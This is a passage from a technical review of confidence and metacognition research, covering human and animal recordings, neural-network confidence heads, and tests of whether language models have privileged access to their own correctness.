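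This is evidence against the idea that pressing the key supplies useful information, but it is a poor test of the second-order model. People did not know in advance whether they would have to report a decision, so they had reason to make one every time, and a silent decision can inform a monitor as well as a reported one. The experimenters also had to guess the silent decisions from the tracking keys, and where they could check, their guesses matched the reported decisions on only about 65% of trials. The plausible range for the difference in M-ratio between reported and silent decisions ran from −1.42 to 0.89, which is consistent with a large effect in either direction.

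Fleming and Daw describe an experiment that gives more direct evidence. Magnetic pulses stimulated the part of the brain that prepares movements. When the stimulation conflicted with the person's response, confidence in right answers fell, and when it matched the response, confidence rose. Accuracy stayed the same in both cases.

Even a clear effect of answering would not show that the monitor has access to x, because the answer is public and an outside observer with a separate sample would gain from it in the same way. If the answer adds information, the monitor must have had less than full access to the decision variable.

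### Neglect of evidence against the answer

In the simplest models of a choice between two options, ideal confidence depends on the difference between the evidence for each. But people's confidence often depends mostly on the evidence for the option they chose, a tendency psychologists call the *positive-evidence bias*. Experimenters test for it by increasing the signal and the noise together, or the evidence for both options, so that accuracy stays the same. A monitor with this bias will still become more confident.

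The bias seems to show that confidence has its own variable, because the choice uses both sides of the evidence and confidence seems to use only one. Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues tested this with a network in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* (2023). An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers. One output layer uses these numbers to name the class, and another uses them to predict the probability that this answer is right. They trained 100 copies of the network on images that varied in contrast and noise, and included nothing to encourage a bias.

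The bias appeared for handwritten digits, for photographs, and for a tilt-judgement task in which the network earned rewards and could decline to answer. It changed with the training images:

| What varied during training on digits | Effect of raising signal and noise together |
|---|---|
| Contrast and noise | Confidence rose by 0.05 |
| Contrast only | Confidence rose by 0.27 |
| Noise only | Confidence fell |
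| Neither the ratio of contrast to noise nor, therefore, the difficulty they set | No difference |

When only contrast varies, high-contrast images are more likely to be answered correctly, so the head learns to rely on contrast. When only noise varies, it learns to rely on low noise. The bias therefore reflects the conditions in which the head learned to predict errors, and both a readout and a re-estimator could acquire it.

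Webb and colleagues also examined the encoder's output in networks trained on two digits. Two directions accounted for more than 97% of its variation. The first predicted the network's choice almost perfectly. The second accounted for 90% of the variation in confidence and closely followed the absolute value of the first, which is roughly what we would expect if confidence is read out from the same signal as the choice. The absolute value of the first direction also showed the same biases as the confidence head, so the biases do not require separate evidence for confidence.

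The finding makes a readout plausible but does not establish one. Training adjusted the encoder for both tasks at once, so the encoder could have learned to compute the second direction from the image alongside the first. If the confidence layer is linear, as the classification layer is, it cannot take an absolute value and has to use the second direction. Shifting the encoder's output along the first direction alone would then change the support for the answer but not the confidence.

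Recordings can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making one variable look like two. When Webb and colleagues estimated the evidence from all the network's layers at once, as researchers do with recordings of the whole brain, choices seemed to depend on the evidence for and against the chosen option, while confidence seemed to depend little on the evidence against it. The difference disappeared when they used only the encoder's final layer. Mixing signals from different stages of processing may therefore explain part of the apparent evidence for two variables in the brain.

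Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming (2026), in *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces*, show that even an ideal observer can have the bias, if it considers more possibilities than the experimenter offers. Let x_j be the evidence for possibility j and μ the strength of the signal. When all the possibilities are equally likely beforehand, confidence in the chosen one, a, is

exp(μx_a) / Σ_j exp(μx_j)

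With two possibilities, evidence for the choice and evidence against it have equal and opposite effects on confidence. With ten, the evidence against the choice is spread over nine rivals. If the rivals are equally supported, a small change in the evidence for the choice moves confidence nine times as much as the same change in the evidence for one rival. Kozyra and colleagues retrained the networks of Webb and colleagues on between two and ten digits and found that the number of digits affected the strength of the bias in those networks too.

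It is also unclear how much the bias explains in people. According to *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* (2024), models built on the bias usually rank poorly against models that use noisy confidence or the visibility of the stimulus. A model built on the bias did perform best on one of the three data sets that Shekhar and Rahnev used. *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making* (2025) divides the existing explanations into models with separate mechanisms for choice and confidence and models in which both arise from the same evidence, but the bias alone is not enough to tell which kind is correct.

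### Signatures against models

The table assumes two equally likely classes, a fixed and optimally placed criterion, and monitors that use their inputs optimally. The last row describes the change that defines tracking. Only this row distinguishes the re-estimator from all three monitors that receive x, and it cannot be filled in with ratings collected in the ordinary way.

| Pattern | Readout | Noisy readout | Post-decisional | Re-estimator |
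|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-pattern, when the monitor cannot perceive strength | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Confidence below 50% | no | no | yes | yes |
| M-ratio above 1 | no | no | yes | if its sample is good enough |
| Better separation of errors once the monitor has the answer | no | yes | no | yes |
| Neglect of evidence against the answer | possible | possible | possible | possible |
| Confidence follows x while the input and the answer stay fixed | yes | yes | yes | no |

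## Holding the input fixed while the internal state varies

The last row of that table needs a different kind of data. The experimenter presents one input many times, records the decision variable x and the confidence on each run, and checks whether the two rise and fall together. The test works only if x varies between runs, as it does in the running example and in brains. Most trained networks produce the same x every time, so the experimenter has to create the variation.

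### A correlation within each input and answer

Confidence is about the chosen answer and x is about the classes, so they first need to be put on the same scale. Let L be the monitor's log-odds that the answer a is right. The *signed confidence*, aL, is positive when the monitor favours class +1 and negative when it favours class −1. The statistic is the correlation between aL and x over repeats of one input. For the readout, aL equals 2x, so the correlation is 1.

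For the re-estimator, aL is 2y + 1.67a. Its sample y has no connection with x, but the answer a is the sign of x, and this alone produces a correlation of 0.34. The experimenter therefore has to compare only runs that gave the same answer. For an input of class +1, the results are:

| Monitor | Correlation of its evidence with x, all runs | Correlation of its signed confidence with x, runs answered +1 |
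|---|---|---|
| Readout | 1 | 1 |
| Noisy readout | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Post-decisional, with an equally good late sample | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Re-estimator | 0 | 0 |

The same recordings can show whether the monitor has evidence that the decision did not use. Fleming and Daw point out that if an experimenter could observe the decision variable on every trial, a first-order monitor's confidence would rise with the variable's distance from the criterion on both right answers and errors. A rise within either group is evidence of tracking. At a distance of 0.5, the readout's log-odds are 1 for both right answers and errors. The post-decisional monitor averages 3 on right answers and −1 on errors, and the re-estimator averages 3.67 and −0.33. The gap of 4 in each monitor comes from the sample that the decision did not use, so a gap between right answers and errors at the same distance is evidence of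 additional information.

Telling the two monitors apart requires repeating a single image, because images of the same class still differ in grain. Across many such images, the monitor that shares the image's grain with the classifier produces the same data as the one that receives x. When one image is repeated, the grain is constant, and the correlation between the monitor's evidence and x falls from 0.6 to 0 for the monitor that shares the grain and to 0.43 for the one that receives x.

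Experimenters also have to compute the correlation within each input before averaging, because some inputs get higher confidence than others. In the digit experiment of Shekhar and colleagues, when people answered correctly, they were most confident about the digit 8 and least confident about the digit 1. *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* analyses an experiment in which people repeatedly judged which of two irregular lines was longer, for 40 pairs of lines. Their choices and confidence were partly reproducible within and across people, so confidence depended partly on the pair. If an experimenter pooled easy and hard inputs, a monitor that responded only to difficulty would appear to track the distance of x from the criterion.

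When the first-order state consists of thousands of numbers, a single correlation may miss a complicated dependence. The general statistic is the *conditional mutual information* between confidence C and state X, which is the average over all runs of

log₂ [ p(C, X | input, answer) / ( p(C | input, answer) × p(X | input, answer) ) ]

Conditional mutual information measures how many bits of information confidence provides about the internal state once the input and answer are known. It is zero only if confidence and the state are independent given the input and answer. But it doesn't show the direction of the relationship, which matters for tracking, and it is hard to estimate for large states, so the correlation is a better place to start.

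### Recordings from animals and people

Kepecs and colleagues (2008) recorded from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex while rats sorted odours into two categories. According to *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012), firing rates differed between correct choices and errors after the rat had chosen but before it learned the outcome. The difference remained when the choices were equally difficult, and the history of recent rewards did not explain it. A model in which two tallies of evidence race towards a limit, and confidence is the difference between them, reproduced the firing.

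This counts against a score based only on how hard the odour is, but it does not rule out a re-estimator. Each odour has only one right category, so a right answer and an error to the same odour are different answers, and the re-estimator's log-odds differ by 4 between them on average. The firing would show tracking only if it followed the evidence across trials with the same odour and the same choice.

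Trials of equal difficulty can also differ in their input. In *The construction of confidence in a perceptual decision*, people watched moving dots for 0.7 seconds. The share of dots moving together was set so that people answered correctly 67% of the time, but the motion fluctuated around its set strength, so the evidence differed between trials. The study measured these fluctuations to find their effect on choices.

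Kiani and Shadlen came closer to recording x itself. Their monkeys judged the direction of moving dots by looking at one of two targets, and on some trials a third target offered a smaller but certain reward. Neurons in the parietal cortex, whose firing builds up with the evidence for a target, fired at an intermediate rate when a monkey took the certain reward. Yeung and Summerfield also report that activity in the delay after the dots disappeared separately influenced this choice, so the monkey's confidence may also depend on later processing. A more recent study, *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, decoded confidence from the same brain area, but cautions that finding the information there does not show that the monkey uses it.

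Studies of uncertainty in the brain often relate neural responses to the uncertainty that people report or that researchers infer from the stimulus, an approach that Walker, Pohl and colleagues (2022) call "descriptive". An estimate based on the stimulus is the same every time that stimulus is repeated, so it cannot explain why confidence varies across repeats.

Geurts, Cooke and colleagues (2022), in *Subjective confidence reflects representation of Bayesian probability in cortex*, estimated uncertainty from brain activity. They scanned 32 people who looked at a striped pattern for 1.5 seconds, rotated a bar to match its tilt and rated their confidence. The researchers used activity in early visual areas to reconstruct a probability distribution over possible tilts on each trial. People were more confident when this distribution was narrower. The researchers also checked this relationship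 after removing the effect of tilt, because people judge horizontal and vertical stripes more precisely than oblique ones.

The estimate of uncertainty was crude. After controlling for tilt, the width of the distribution had a correlation of only 0.10 with the variability of people's reports (uncertainty range −0.02 to 0.21). Confidence was unrelated to the overall strength of activity in these areas (correlation 0.006), so it is unlikely that people felt surer just because their visual cortex was more active. A harder problem is that early visual areas supply most later visual processing. Noise there could reach the decision and a separate monitor by different routes, so confidence would follow the noise even if the monitor did not read it from the decision process.

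In their experiment with tilted patches, Balsdon and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. They found two signals that reflected a person's internal evidence beyond what the patches themselves provided. The signal linked to the decision weakened once people had silently committed to an answer, while the signal linked to confidence continued to reflect new patches. The likely sources of the confidence signal included the orbitofrontal cortex, the region that Kepecs and colleagues had recorded from in rats. These results are evidence against a pure readout in people, though they leave open how much the confidence signal depends on the decision signal.

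### Repeating the noise as well

*Double-pass* experiments present each noisy stimulus twice, with the same noise. In *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*, people completed blocks of 50 trials in which the last 25 repeated the stimuli of the first 25 in a new order. If someone answers differently the second time, the cause must be internal. The share of pairs with matching answers, together with overall accuracy, determines the ratio of internal noise to stimulus noise.

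The classifier in the running example is right 84% of the time. If all the noise in x is internal, two passes over the same input agree 73% of the time. If 60% of the noise variance comes from grain in the image, they agree 83% of the time, and if all of it does, they always agree.

*Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* uses such pairs to study one internal state, the phase of a brain rhythm just before the stimulus. It compares how often the two answers match in favourable and unfavourable phases. *Forgetting in visual working memory* extends the method to confidence ratings by calculating how often each pair of ratings should occur. Its model treats each rating as a range of a single internal response and has no separate variable for the decision, so it can measure how noisy confidence is but not whether confidence follows x.

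Networks have an advantage here because researchers can record x on both passes. When the two answers match, researchers can measure how much x and confidence changed between passes. Neither change can come from the image. Correlating these changes across many images gives a fixed-input test that needs only two runs per image.

Running a noisy monitor more than once makes the test more sensitive. *Think twice* found that when people judged their confidence in the same decision twice, the average was more informative than the first judgement, and it takes this as partial support for noise that differs between judgements. In a network, an experimenter can freeze x and rerun only the monitor. Averaging the noisy readout's evidence over ten such runs raises its correlation with x, on runs answered +1, from 0.62 to 0.93. For the re-estimator, the expected correlation stays at 0 however many runs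 are averaged.

### Public and private cues in animals

Researchers have long disputed whether animals monitor their own states, and much of the dispute is about which cues the animals use. In an *uncertain-option* task, an animal can decline a hard choice. J. David Smith and colleagues review many experiments in which some animals decline selectively when the choice is difficult. Fleming and colleagues class declining by itself as first-order behaviour. An animal might decline only because it has learned that certain stimuli rarely lead to a reward.

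Robert Hampton's distinction between public and private cues makes it possible to test whether confidence tracks an internal state. An observer could also use public cues, such as stimulus difficulty, reward history and the animal's own hesitation, but the strength of the animal's memory is private. In one of his experiments, rhesus monkeys saw an image and, after a delay, accepted or declined a memory test before the test images appeared. They did better on tests they had accepted than on tests they could not decline. The difficulty of the test display could not have guided their choice, because they had not seen it yet. But some studied images may have been easier to remember than others, which would have given the monkeys a public cue. Comparing accepted and declined tests across repeats of the same image and delay would remove that cue.

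Peter Carruthers raises an objection that such controls don't address. He argues that a weak belief about the stimulus and a desire for the reward are enough to make an animal decline, without any belief about its own belief. Smith and colleagues answer such objections by noting that people report feeling uncertain when they make similar responses. They see no reason to reject for animals an explanation that we accept for people.

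The fixed-input test can show whether an animal uses a private cue, but it has no bearing on Carruthers's objection, because even a readout with a correlation of 1 uses only the strength of its evidence about the stimulus.

Declining also has a practical drawback as a measure, because when the animal declines, there is no answer to hold fixed. Fleming and colleagues describe work in which Kepecs and Mainen instead measured how long an animal would wait for a reward after choosing. Every trial then has both an answer and a waiting time, so researchers can compare waiting times across trials with the same stimulus and the same choice.

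### Creating variation in a deterministic network

In a network without internal randomness, repeating an input always produces the same internal state x and the same confidence. Their correlation is then undefined and their mutual information given the input is zero, even if the monitor reads x perfectly. This zero is therefore not evidence that the monitor lacks access to x.

*Dropout* can vary the internal state by setting a random selection of a layer's units to zero on each run. Many networks are trained with dropout, which is usually switched off afterwards, so the experimenter only has to leave it on. The method assumes that the network handles the resulting states normally, which is most plausible if it was trained with dropout in the same layers and at the same rate. Dropout should stay off inside the monitor, since noise there would weaken the correlation.

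*Injected noise* adds random numbers to the activations of a chosen layer. It works in any network and lets the experimenter control where the variation starts and how large it is. Experimenters who use it assume that the noisy states resemble states that real inputs produce. A monitor that works well on ordinary states may fail on ones unlike any in its training, and the test would then miss a real connection. Experimenters can reduce this risk by keeping the noise smaller than the natural differences between inputs of the same class.

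Language models usually choose their words at random, but this does not make their internal states vary while the input is held fixed. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next word and only then draws one. The states are therefore the same on every run until the first draw, and after it they differ only because the text so far differs. The prompt and the full text of the answer together determine every state.

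Suppose a model answers a question with "Paris" on 70 runs and "Lyon" on 30, and its confidence is higher for Paris. Confidence then correlates with the hidden states at the end of the answer, because both depend on the word. A separate model given the question and answer could produce the same pattern, so the experimenter has to condition on the answer text. Among the 70 "Paris" runs, nothing varies, so they contain no data for the test. If some of them used a longer sentence, the remaining variation is in the wording, which any observer can read.

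People's answers to a repeated question vary in a similar way. *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* gives the example of someone who chooses between jogging and swimming on seven occasions. The theory behind the paper predicts that she will be more confident when she gives her usual answer. The re-estimator in the running example would show the same difference on average, so a result like this does not establish access to x.

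Hidden reasoning is a partial exception. Some language models write out reasoning that the user doesn't receive, and this reasoning can vary between runs that end in the same visible answer. If confidence varies with the reasoning, the model is using information that the user lacks but that someone with the full transcript would have. To look for a connection between confidence and internal states that goes beyond the text, an experimenter can give the model the same finished answer on every run and vary its internal states with dropout or injected noise.

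### Noise that gives the wrong result

Noise that enters before the decision and the monitor separate reaches both. Suppose a classifier and a re-estimator share the first layers of a network, and each later adds its own noise with variance 1. If the experimenter injects noise with variance 1 into the shared layers, the classifier's x and the monitor's y have a correlation of 0.5 at a fixed input, even though the monitor receives nothing from x.

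Experiments with people have the same ambiguity. In *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency*, Caziot and Mamassian (2021) biased people's perception by adapting them to a stimulus in one experiment and by changing the preceding stimuli in another. Confidence moved with the biased perception, and people were unaware of how biased it was. Confidence therefore followed their internal state even where that state misrepresented the stimulus. But adaptation may change early stages of vision, and a monitor that received its own input from those stages would have the same bias.

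The noise should therefore enter on the classifier's side, after the two routes split. In ConfidNet, the confidence head that Corbière and colleagues attached to an image classifier, the routes split at the penultimate layer. Noise added to the classifier's final scores changes the support for its answer but cannot reach the head, so the head doesn't track those scores. Noise added to the penultimate layer reaches both, and a positive correlation would be consistent with a head that computes its own estimate from the same image features. Once the head has its own copy of the layers, noise anywhere in the original classifier leaves the head's output unchanged.

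ConfidNet's architecture alone determines these results. The test would be more informative for a language model that states its own confidence, but the same layers produce such a model's answer and its confidence, so no point in the network is clearly after the two computations split. Editing specific activations suits such a model better than adding random noise.

A monitor may also respond to unusual activations in general. For example, its log-odds might fall by 1 for every unit that x moves away from 0, because large activations are rare. On runs answered +1, this monitor's correlation with x is −1. Its conditional mutual information with x is as high as the readout's, so only the sign of the correlation distinguishes this monitor from the readout.

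In a large network, even the sign can mislead, because strong noise often weakens the support for an answer, and a monitor that only detects strong noise may therefore lower its confidence at the right times. Injecting each noise pattern twice, once as it is and once with every value negated, addresses this problem. The two versions are equally large but usually push x in opposite directions. If the answer is the same both times, a readout gives higher confidence when the push supports that answer, while a monitor that responds only to the amount of noise gives the same confidence both times.

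### Running the test

The numbers below are one reasonable choice for a network with a separate monitor.

1. Choose 50 inputs, including some near ties. Inject noise on the classifier's side and run each input 200 times, recording x, the answer and the confidence. With more than two classes, use the score of the chosen class minus the score of its closest rival as x, and leave the confidence unsigned.
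2. Group the runs by input and answer. For a language model, a group should contain only runs with exactly the same answer text. Drop groups with fewer than 20 runs.
3. Compute the correlation between signed confidence and x in each group, and average the results, giving larger groups more weight. If confidence never varies within a group, count its correlation as 0.
4. Shuffle the confidence values among the runs within each group and compute the average again. Do this 9,999 times. The p-value is the number of shuffled averages at least as high as the real one, plus 1, divided by 10,000.

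Shuffling within groups preserves the differences between inputs and between answers, so those differences cannot produce a false positive. With about 10,000 runs, the shuffled averages have a standard deviation of roughly 0.01, so a true correlation of 0.05 would be easy to detect. A result near zero would mean that any tracking under this kind of noise is very weak.

The experimenter should run the same analysis on two artificial monitors. The first is the noisy readout, built by hand from the recorded x, which should give a clearly positive correlation. The second is a separate copy of the network that receives the same inputs, has its own noise and compares its result with the classifier's answer. If the second monitor's correlation is also clearly positive, the grouping did not hold the input or the answer fixed.

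## Comparing the monitor with an outside observer

The fixed-input test requires someone to disturb the network internally and record its states. An easier test, which needs only predictions, compares the monitor's type-2 area with that of a second predictor trained to forecast the same errors without receiving anything from inside the network. If the second predictor does equally well, the monitor's success is not evidence of *privileged access*, which means using information about the system's state that an observer of its input and output lacks. The monitor may still have privileged access, but it could have reached the same score without it.

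If the monitor wins, the conclusion depends on how good the outsider was. A large model's hidden states encode a question in great detail, so a monitor that uses them can beat a weak outsider simply by understanding the question better. Experimenters can guard against this with stronger outsiders:

| Outside observer | What it can use | What could still explain a monitor's win |
|---|---|---|
| Table of question types and domains | Past accuracy on each kind of question | Anything else in the question, such as how obscure a name is |
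| Small text embedder | Topic, wording and form | Knowledge of the subject, which a small model lacks |
| Another capable model | The question and its own knowledge | A better encoding of the question than the other model has |
| Same architecture, retrained from another random seed | Whatever the design and the training data determine | Features peculiar to this one trained network |

Each outside observer should learn from the same record of right and wrong answers as the monitor. Otherwise, the monitor may predict better only because of its training data. If the monitor receives the network's answer, the observer should too. An *input-only baseline*, which sees only the question, is a fair comparison only for a monitor that predicts success before the network answers.

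The retrained network is the strongest of these outside observers. Retraining takes little compute for an image classifier, but for a large language model it means repeating the whole training, and the studies below use other companies' models instead. An exact copy of the network would be too strong a comparison, because even a monitor that read the network's internal states perfectly could only tie with it.

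### Shortcuts in the question

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured how well an outside observer could predict, from a factual question alone, whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer it correctly.

One easy shortcut is to recognise the type of question. On Mintaka, a set of factual questions, the model was right on 73% of yes/no questions and 40% of questions with a numerical answer. Other shortcuts come from the marking. One question in ParaRel, another set, asks which field Daniel Bernoulli worked in and accepts only "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A predictor can learn that answers about fields of work are often marked wrong without learning anything about what the model knows.

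Because nobody can list every shortcut, Seo and colleagues estimate their combined effect. They train a predictor on the output of sBERT, a text embedder with 22.7 million parameters, and call its score the *approximate question-side effect*, or AQE. They assume a model this small captures the topic and form of a question but stores too few facts to answer it.

| Data set | AQE, as an area | After removing cues | Change to the data |
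|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.58 | Test topics absent from training |
| HotpotQA | 0.70 | 0.55 | No comparison questions |
| Explain | 0.69 | 0.62 | Test topics absent from training |
| HaluEval | 0.68 | – | – |
| SimpleQuestions | 0.68 | – | – |
| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.62 | No yes/no or numerical questions, and test topics absent from training |

These scores are high for a predictor whose only information about LLaMA is the model's past results. On ParaRel, a probe (a small network trained on LLaMA's hidden states) scored 0.89, only slightly above the embedder's 0.83. The probe's score fell to 0.70 on new topics, so it had also relied heavily on topic.

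Seo and colleagues subtract the AQE from the probe's area and treat the remainder as the contribution of self-awareness. On ParaRel, the remainder is 6 points on the original data and 13 points on new topics. They take this difference to mean that the probe relies more on the model's own state when shortcuts are weak.

The subtraction is hard to defend, because areas do not add. Suppose that the question and the model's state provide independent evidence about success, each normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers. Let z(A) be the area A converted into standard deviations, as in the calculation of d′. Then the areas combine as

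z(both)² = z(question)² + z(state)²

On this assumption, the area for the state alone would fall from 0.78 on the original ParaRel data to 0.69 on new topics, and the remainder would double. The remainder is small on the original data mainly because it is hard to raise an area that is already high.

The remainder is also hard to interpret. LLaMA's hidden states encode details of the question that a small embedder misses, and the subtraction counts all of these as self-awareness. The opposite error occurs with famous names. LLaMA is more likely to know about famous people, so a probe that detected successful recall would make many of the same predictions as an embedder that recognised fame. The subtraction attributes all of this overlap to the question. The arithmetic also seems to contain a slip. The published remainders for the original HotpotQA and Mintaka data, 12.2 and 8.5 points, match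 a subtraction of HaluEval's figures. With the correct figures, both are 10.4.

None of this affects the AQE's use as a baseline. If a monitor scores 0.80 on HotpotQA, the relevant margin is its 0.10 advantage over a predictor with no access to the model, not its 0.30 advantage over chance.

Seo and colleagues also tested a monitor that can carry much less information about topic. They told the model to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of its leading candidates for the first token (a word or part of a word). On ParaRel, this confidence measure had an area of 0.69 on the original data and 0.73 on new topics, where the probe's area was slightly lower, at 0.70. The probabilities therefore seem to reflect something more specific than topic, though it may still be a property of the question.

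### Other language models as observers

Xiao and colleagues used an outside observer that, unlike a small embedder, can judge whether an answer is true. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own correctness and each other's on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. When the predictors saw the answers, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5% of MMLU right and Llama gets 78.3%.

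They then hid the answers, so that knowing the right one would help less. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. They conclude that models have little or no private information about their own correctness. But Llama is right about 78% of the time, so always predicting "right" would have been about as accurate. The two results may therefore show only that neither model could infer much from the question about whether Llama would be right.

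Stronger evidence comes from their general predictor, which they trained on the records of eight models. It predicted the correctness of Qwen3-8B's answers with an area of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record. Both predictors started from Qwen3-8B, but the general one had about eight times as many training examples, which helped more than training only on Qwen3-8B's record. In a version that saw only the question and the chosen option, leaving out the name of the model that had answered lowered the area only from 0.852 to 0.847, so the predictor mostly judged whether the answer was right, as a re-estimator does.

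### Models that fail on the same questions

A tie between a model and an outsider could have another cause. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of questions and agree in correctness on 80%, meaning that both are right or both are wrong:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 60% | 10% |
| First model wrong | 10% | 20% |

An observer who knows only whether the second model was right on each question can predict the same result for the first. This prediction is correct on 80% of questions and wrong on the 20% where one model is right and the other is wrong. It has a type-2 area of 0.76, even though the observer has no information about the first model's state.

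A probe on the second model's hidden states can work in a similar way. If those states indicate whether the second model will succeed, they also help to predict whether the first will. Both models could then have private information about themselves, and a comparison over all questions would still end in a tie.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tried to remove this effect. They trained probes on a model's hidden states at the end of the question to predict whether its answer would be right. The targets were three models with seven to nine billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B). Each also served as an outside observer of the other two, and an embedding model of similar size was a further observer. The questions came from three factual sets and two mathematical ones. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions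 and 75% of the mathematical ones.

Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all the training questions, then tested them separately on the *disagreement subset*, the questions that exactly one of the two models answered correctly. They did not retrain the probes on this subset because one model's success there always means the other's failure, so a probe could learn to reverse its prediction.

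| Questions | All test questions | Disagreement subset |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | No consistent advantage for a model's own states | Own states better in all nine combinations of model and data set |
| Mathematical | No advantage | No advantage, and outsiders mostly better on one set |

A model's own states have only a small advantage on factual questions. When Ashuach and colleagues added a 32-billion-parameter model to the observers, the three smaller models' own states led by 0.015 to 0.034 in area, averaged over layers, and the lead was statistically significant in seven of the nine combinations. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, the observers led by up to 0.011. On GSM1K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the observers led by at least 0.09 when each probe used its best layer, although each GSM1K disagreement subset had only about 140 to 220 questions.

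On the disagreement subset, a model's own probe can beat the outside observer without carrying any information, because the selection works against the observer. In the example above, the observer has an area of 0 on the disagreements, so even a constant score beats it with an area of 0.5. The probe therefore needs to beat chance as well as the observer. The published percentages imply areas of about 0.50 to 0.57 for the three models' own probes and about 0.48 to 0.56 for the best outside observers. With the best layer, the own probes reached 0.53 to 0.59. The models may have some private information about factual success, but it predicts very little on the questions chosen to reveal it.

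Ashuach and colleagues consider whether the disagreement questions are harder in a way that favours a model's own probe. They argue that difficulty should hurt both probes equally, whereas the outsiders' probes lose more. But the outsiders' probes would lose more in any case, because selecting for disagreement makes their most useful substitute signal misleading.

The difference between facts and mathematics still makes sense, because whether a model can name a film's director depends on what it happened to memorise, which can differ between models of equal ability, while the difficulty of a sum depends more on the sum. On the factual sets, a model's own states gave no advantage in the early layers. The advantage appeared between a quarter and two-fifths of the way through the network, which fits a gradual process of recall. Even so, much of the signal is available to an outside observer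 from the question. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, probes kept between 54% and 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual sets.

As with the recordings from monkeys, finding this information in the hidden states does not show that the model uses it when it states its own confidence.

### Why the outsider can win

Some errors are particularly hard to detect from inside. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied *self-consistent errors*, where a model gives the same wrong answer every time. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further answers, sampled with some randomness, all meant the same as the original. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

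Every method of detection did worse on them. For Llama3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, the areas were:

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in meaning between repeated answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model's own states | 0.92 | 0.79 |

An outside model has an advantage in detecting self-consistent errors because it seldom makes the same ones. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of the cases where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues gave the question and answer to a separate verifier model and trained a probe on the verifier's states. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, a probe on the model's own states had an area under the ROC curve of 0.825. Probes on verifiers with 3 billion parameters reached 0.813, while those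 on verifiers with 70 billion and 72 billion parameters reached 0.874 and 0.869, respectively.

The readout in the running example has the same weakness, because the noise that produces a wrong answer also counts as evidence for it. The re-estimator does not share that noise, and its area is 0.92, compared with 0.80 for the readout. The readout scores lower even though it has perfect access to the state and the re-estimator has none, so scoring below an outside observer does not prove that a monitor fails to read the state.

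A natural remedy is to test whether the monitor adds information to what the outside observer already has. Combining the readout's evidence with the re-estimator's raises the area from 0.92 to 0.95, so the readout contributes something even though it performs worse on its own. But adding a second re-estimator, with a fresh sample of the same quality, would raise the area to 0.98. An improvement therefore shows that the monitor has information the observer lacks, without showing whether that information comes from the decision variable.

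Tan and colleagues ran a version of this test by averaging the two probes' scores, with weights chosen on separate validation data. With a 3-billion-parameter verifier from another model family, each probe got half the weight, and the average scored 0.845, higher than either probe alone. With the 72-billion-parameter verifier, the best weight for the model's own probe was zero, so on these errors the model's own states added nothing useful to what a much larger model could infer from the text.

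### Training both on the same record

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test in which the outside observer has the target model's full behavioural record. A copy of the target (the *self-trained* model) and a different model (the *cross-trained* model) train on the same examples of the target's behaviour. Both then predict how the target would behave on new tasks. If the self-trained model predicts better, the examples alone do not explain its success.

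Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour with 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained to predict it. Binder and colleagues discuss two other explanations for this advantage: the self-trained model may have already memorised knowledge about itself, or cross-training may need more examples.

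A model may need fewer examples to learn to explain its own internals than another model would. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to explain Llama's internals, for example by describing what a feature in its activations represents. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached between 71% and 89% of its final performance on four measures, and Qwen between 24% and 66%. Llama's final performance was also higher. Llama may do better because it already uses these activations in its own processing, whereas Qwen has to learn what they mean.

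Later studies disagree about behaviour:

- Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had models explain their answers and measured how much the explanations helped to predict their behaviour. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other families of models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger.
- Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a particular behaviour, such as a coding mistake that disappears when someone renames two parameters. The cross-trained models did as well as the self-trained ones.
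- *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for models that explained themselves. The explainer's general ability mattered at least as much.
- *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared twelve models' descriptions of their own behaviour with an outside view on nine benchmarks. It calls the descriptions generic, and it found no improvement in more capable models.

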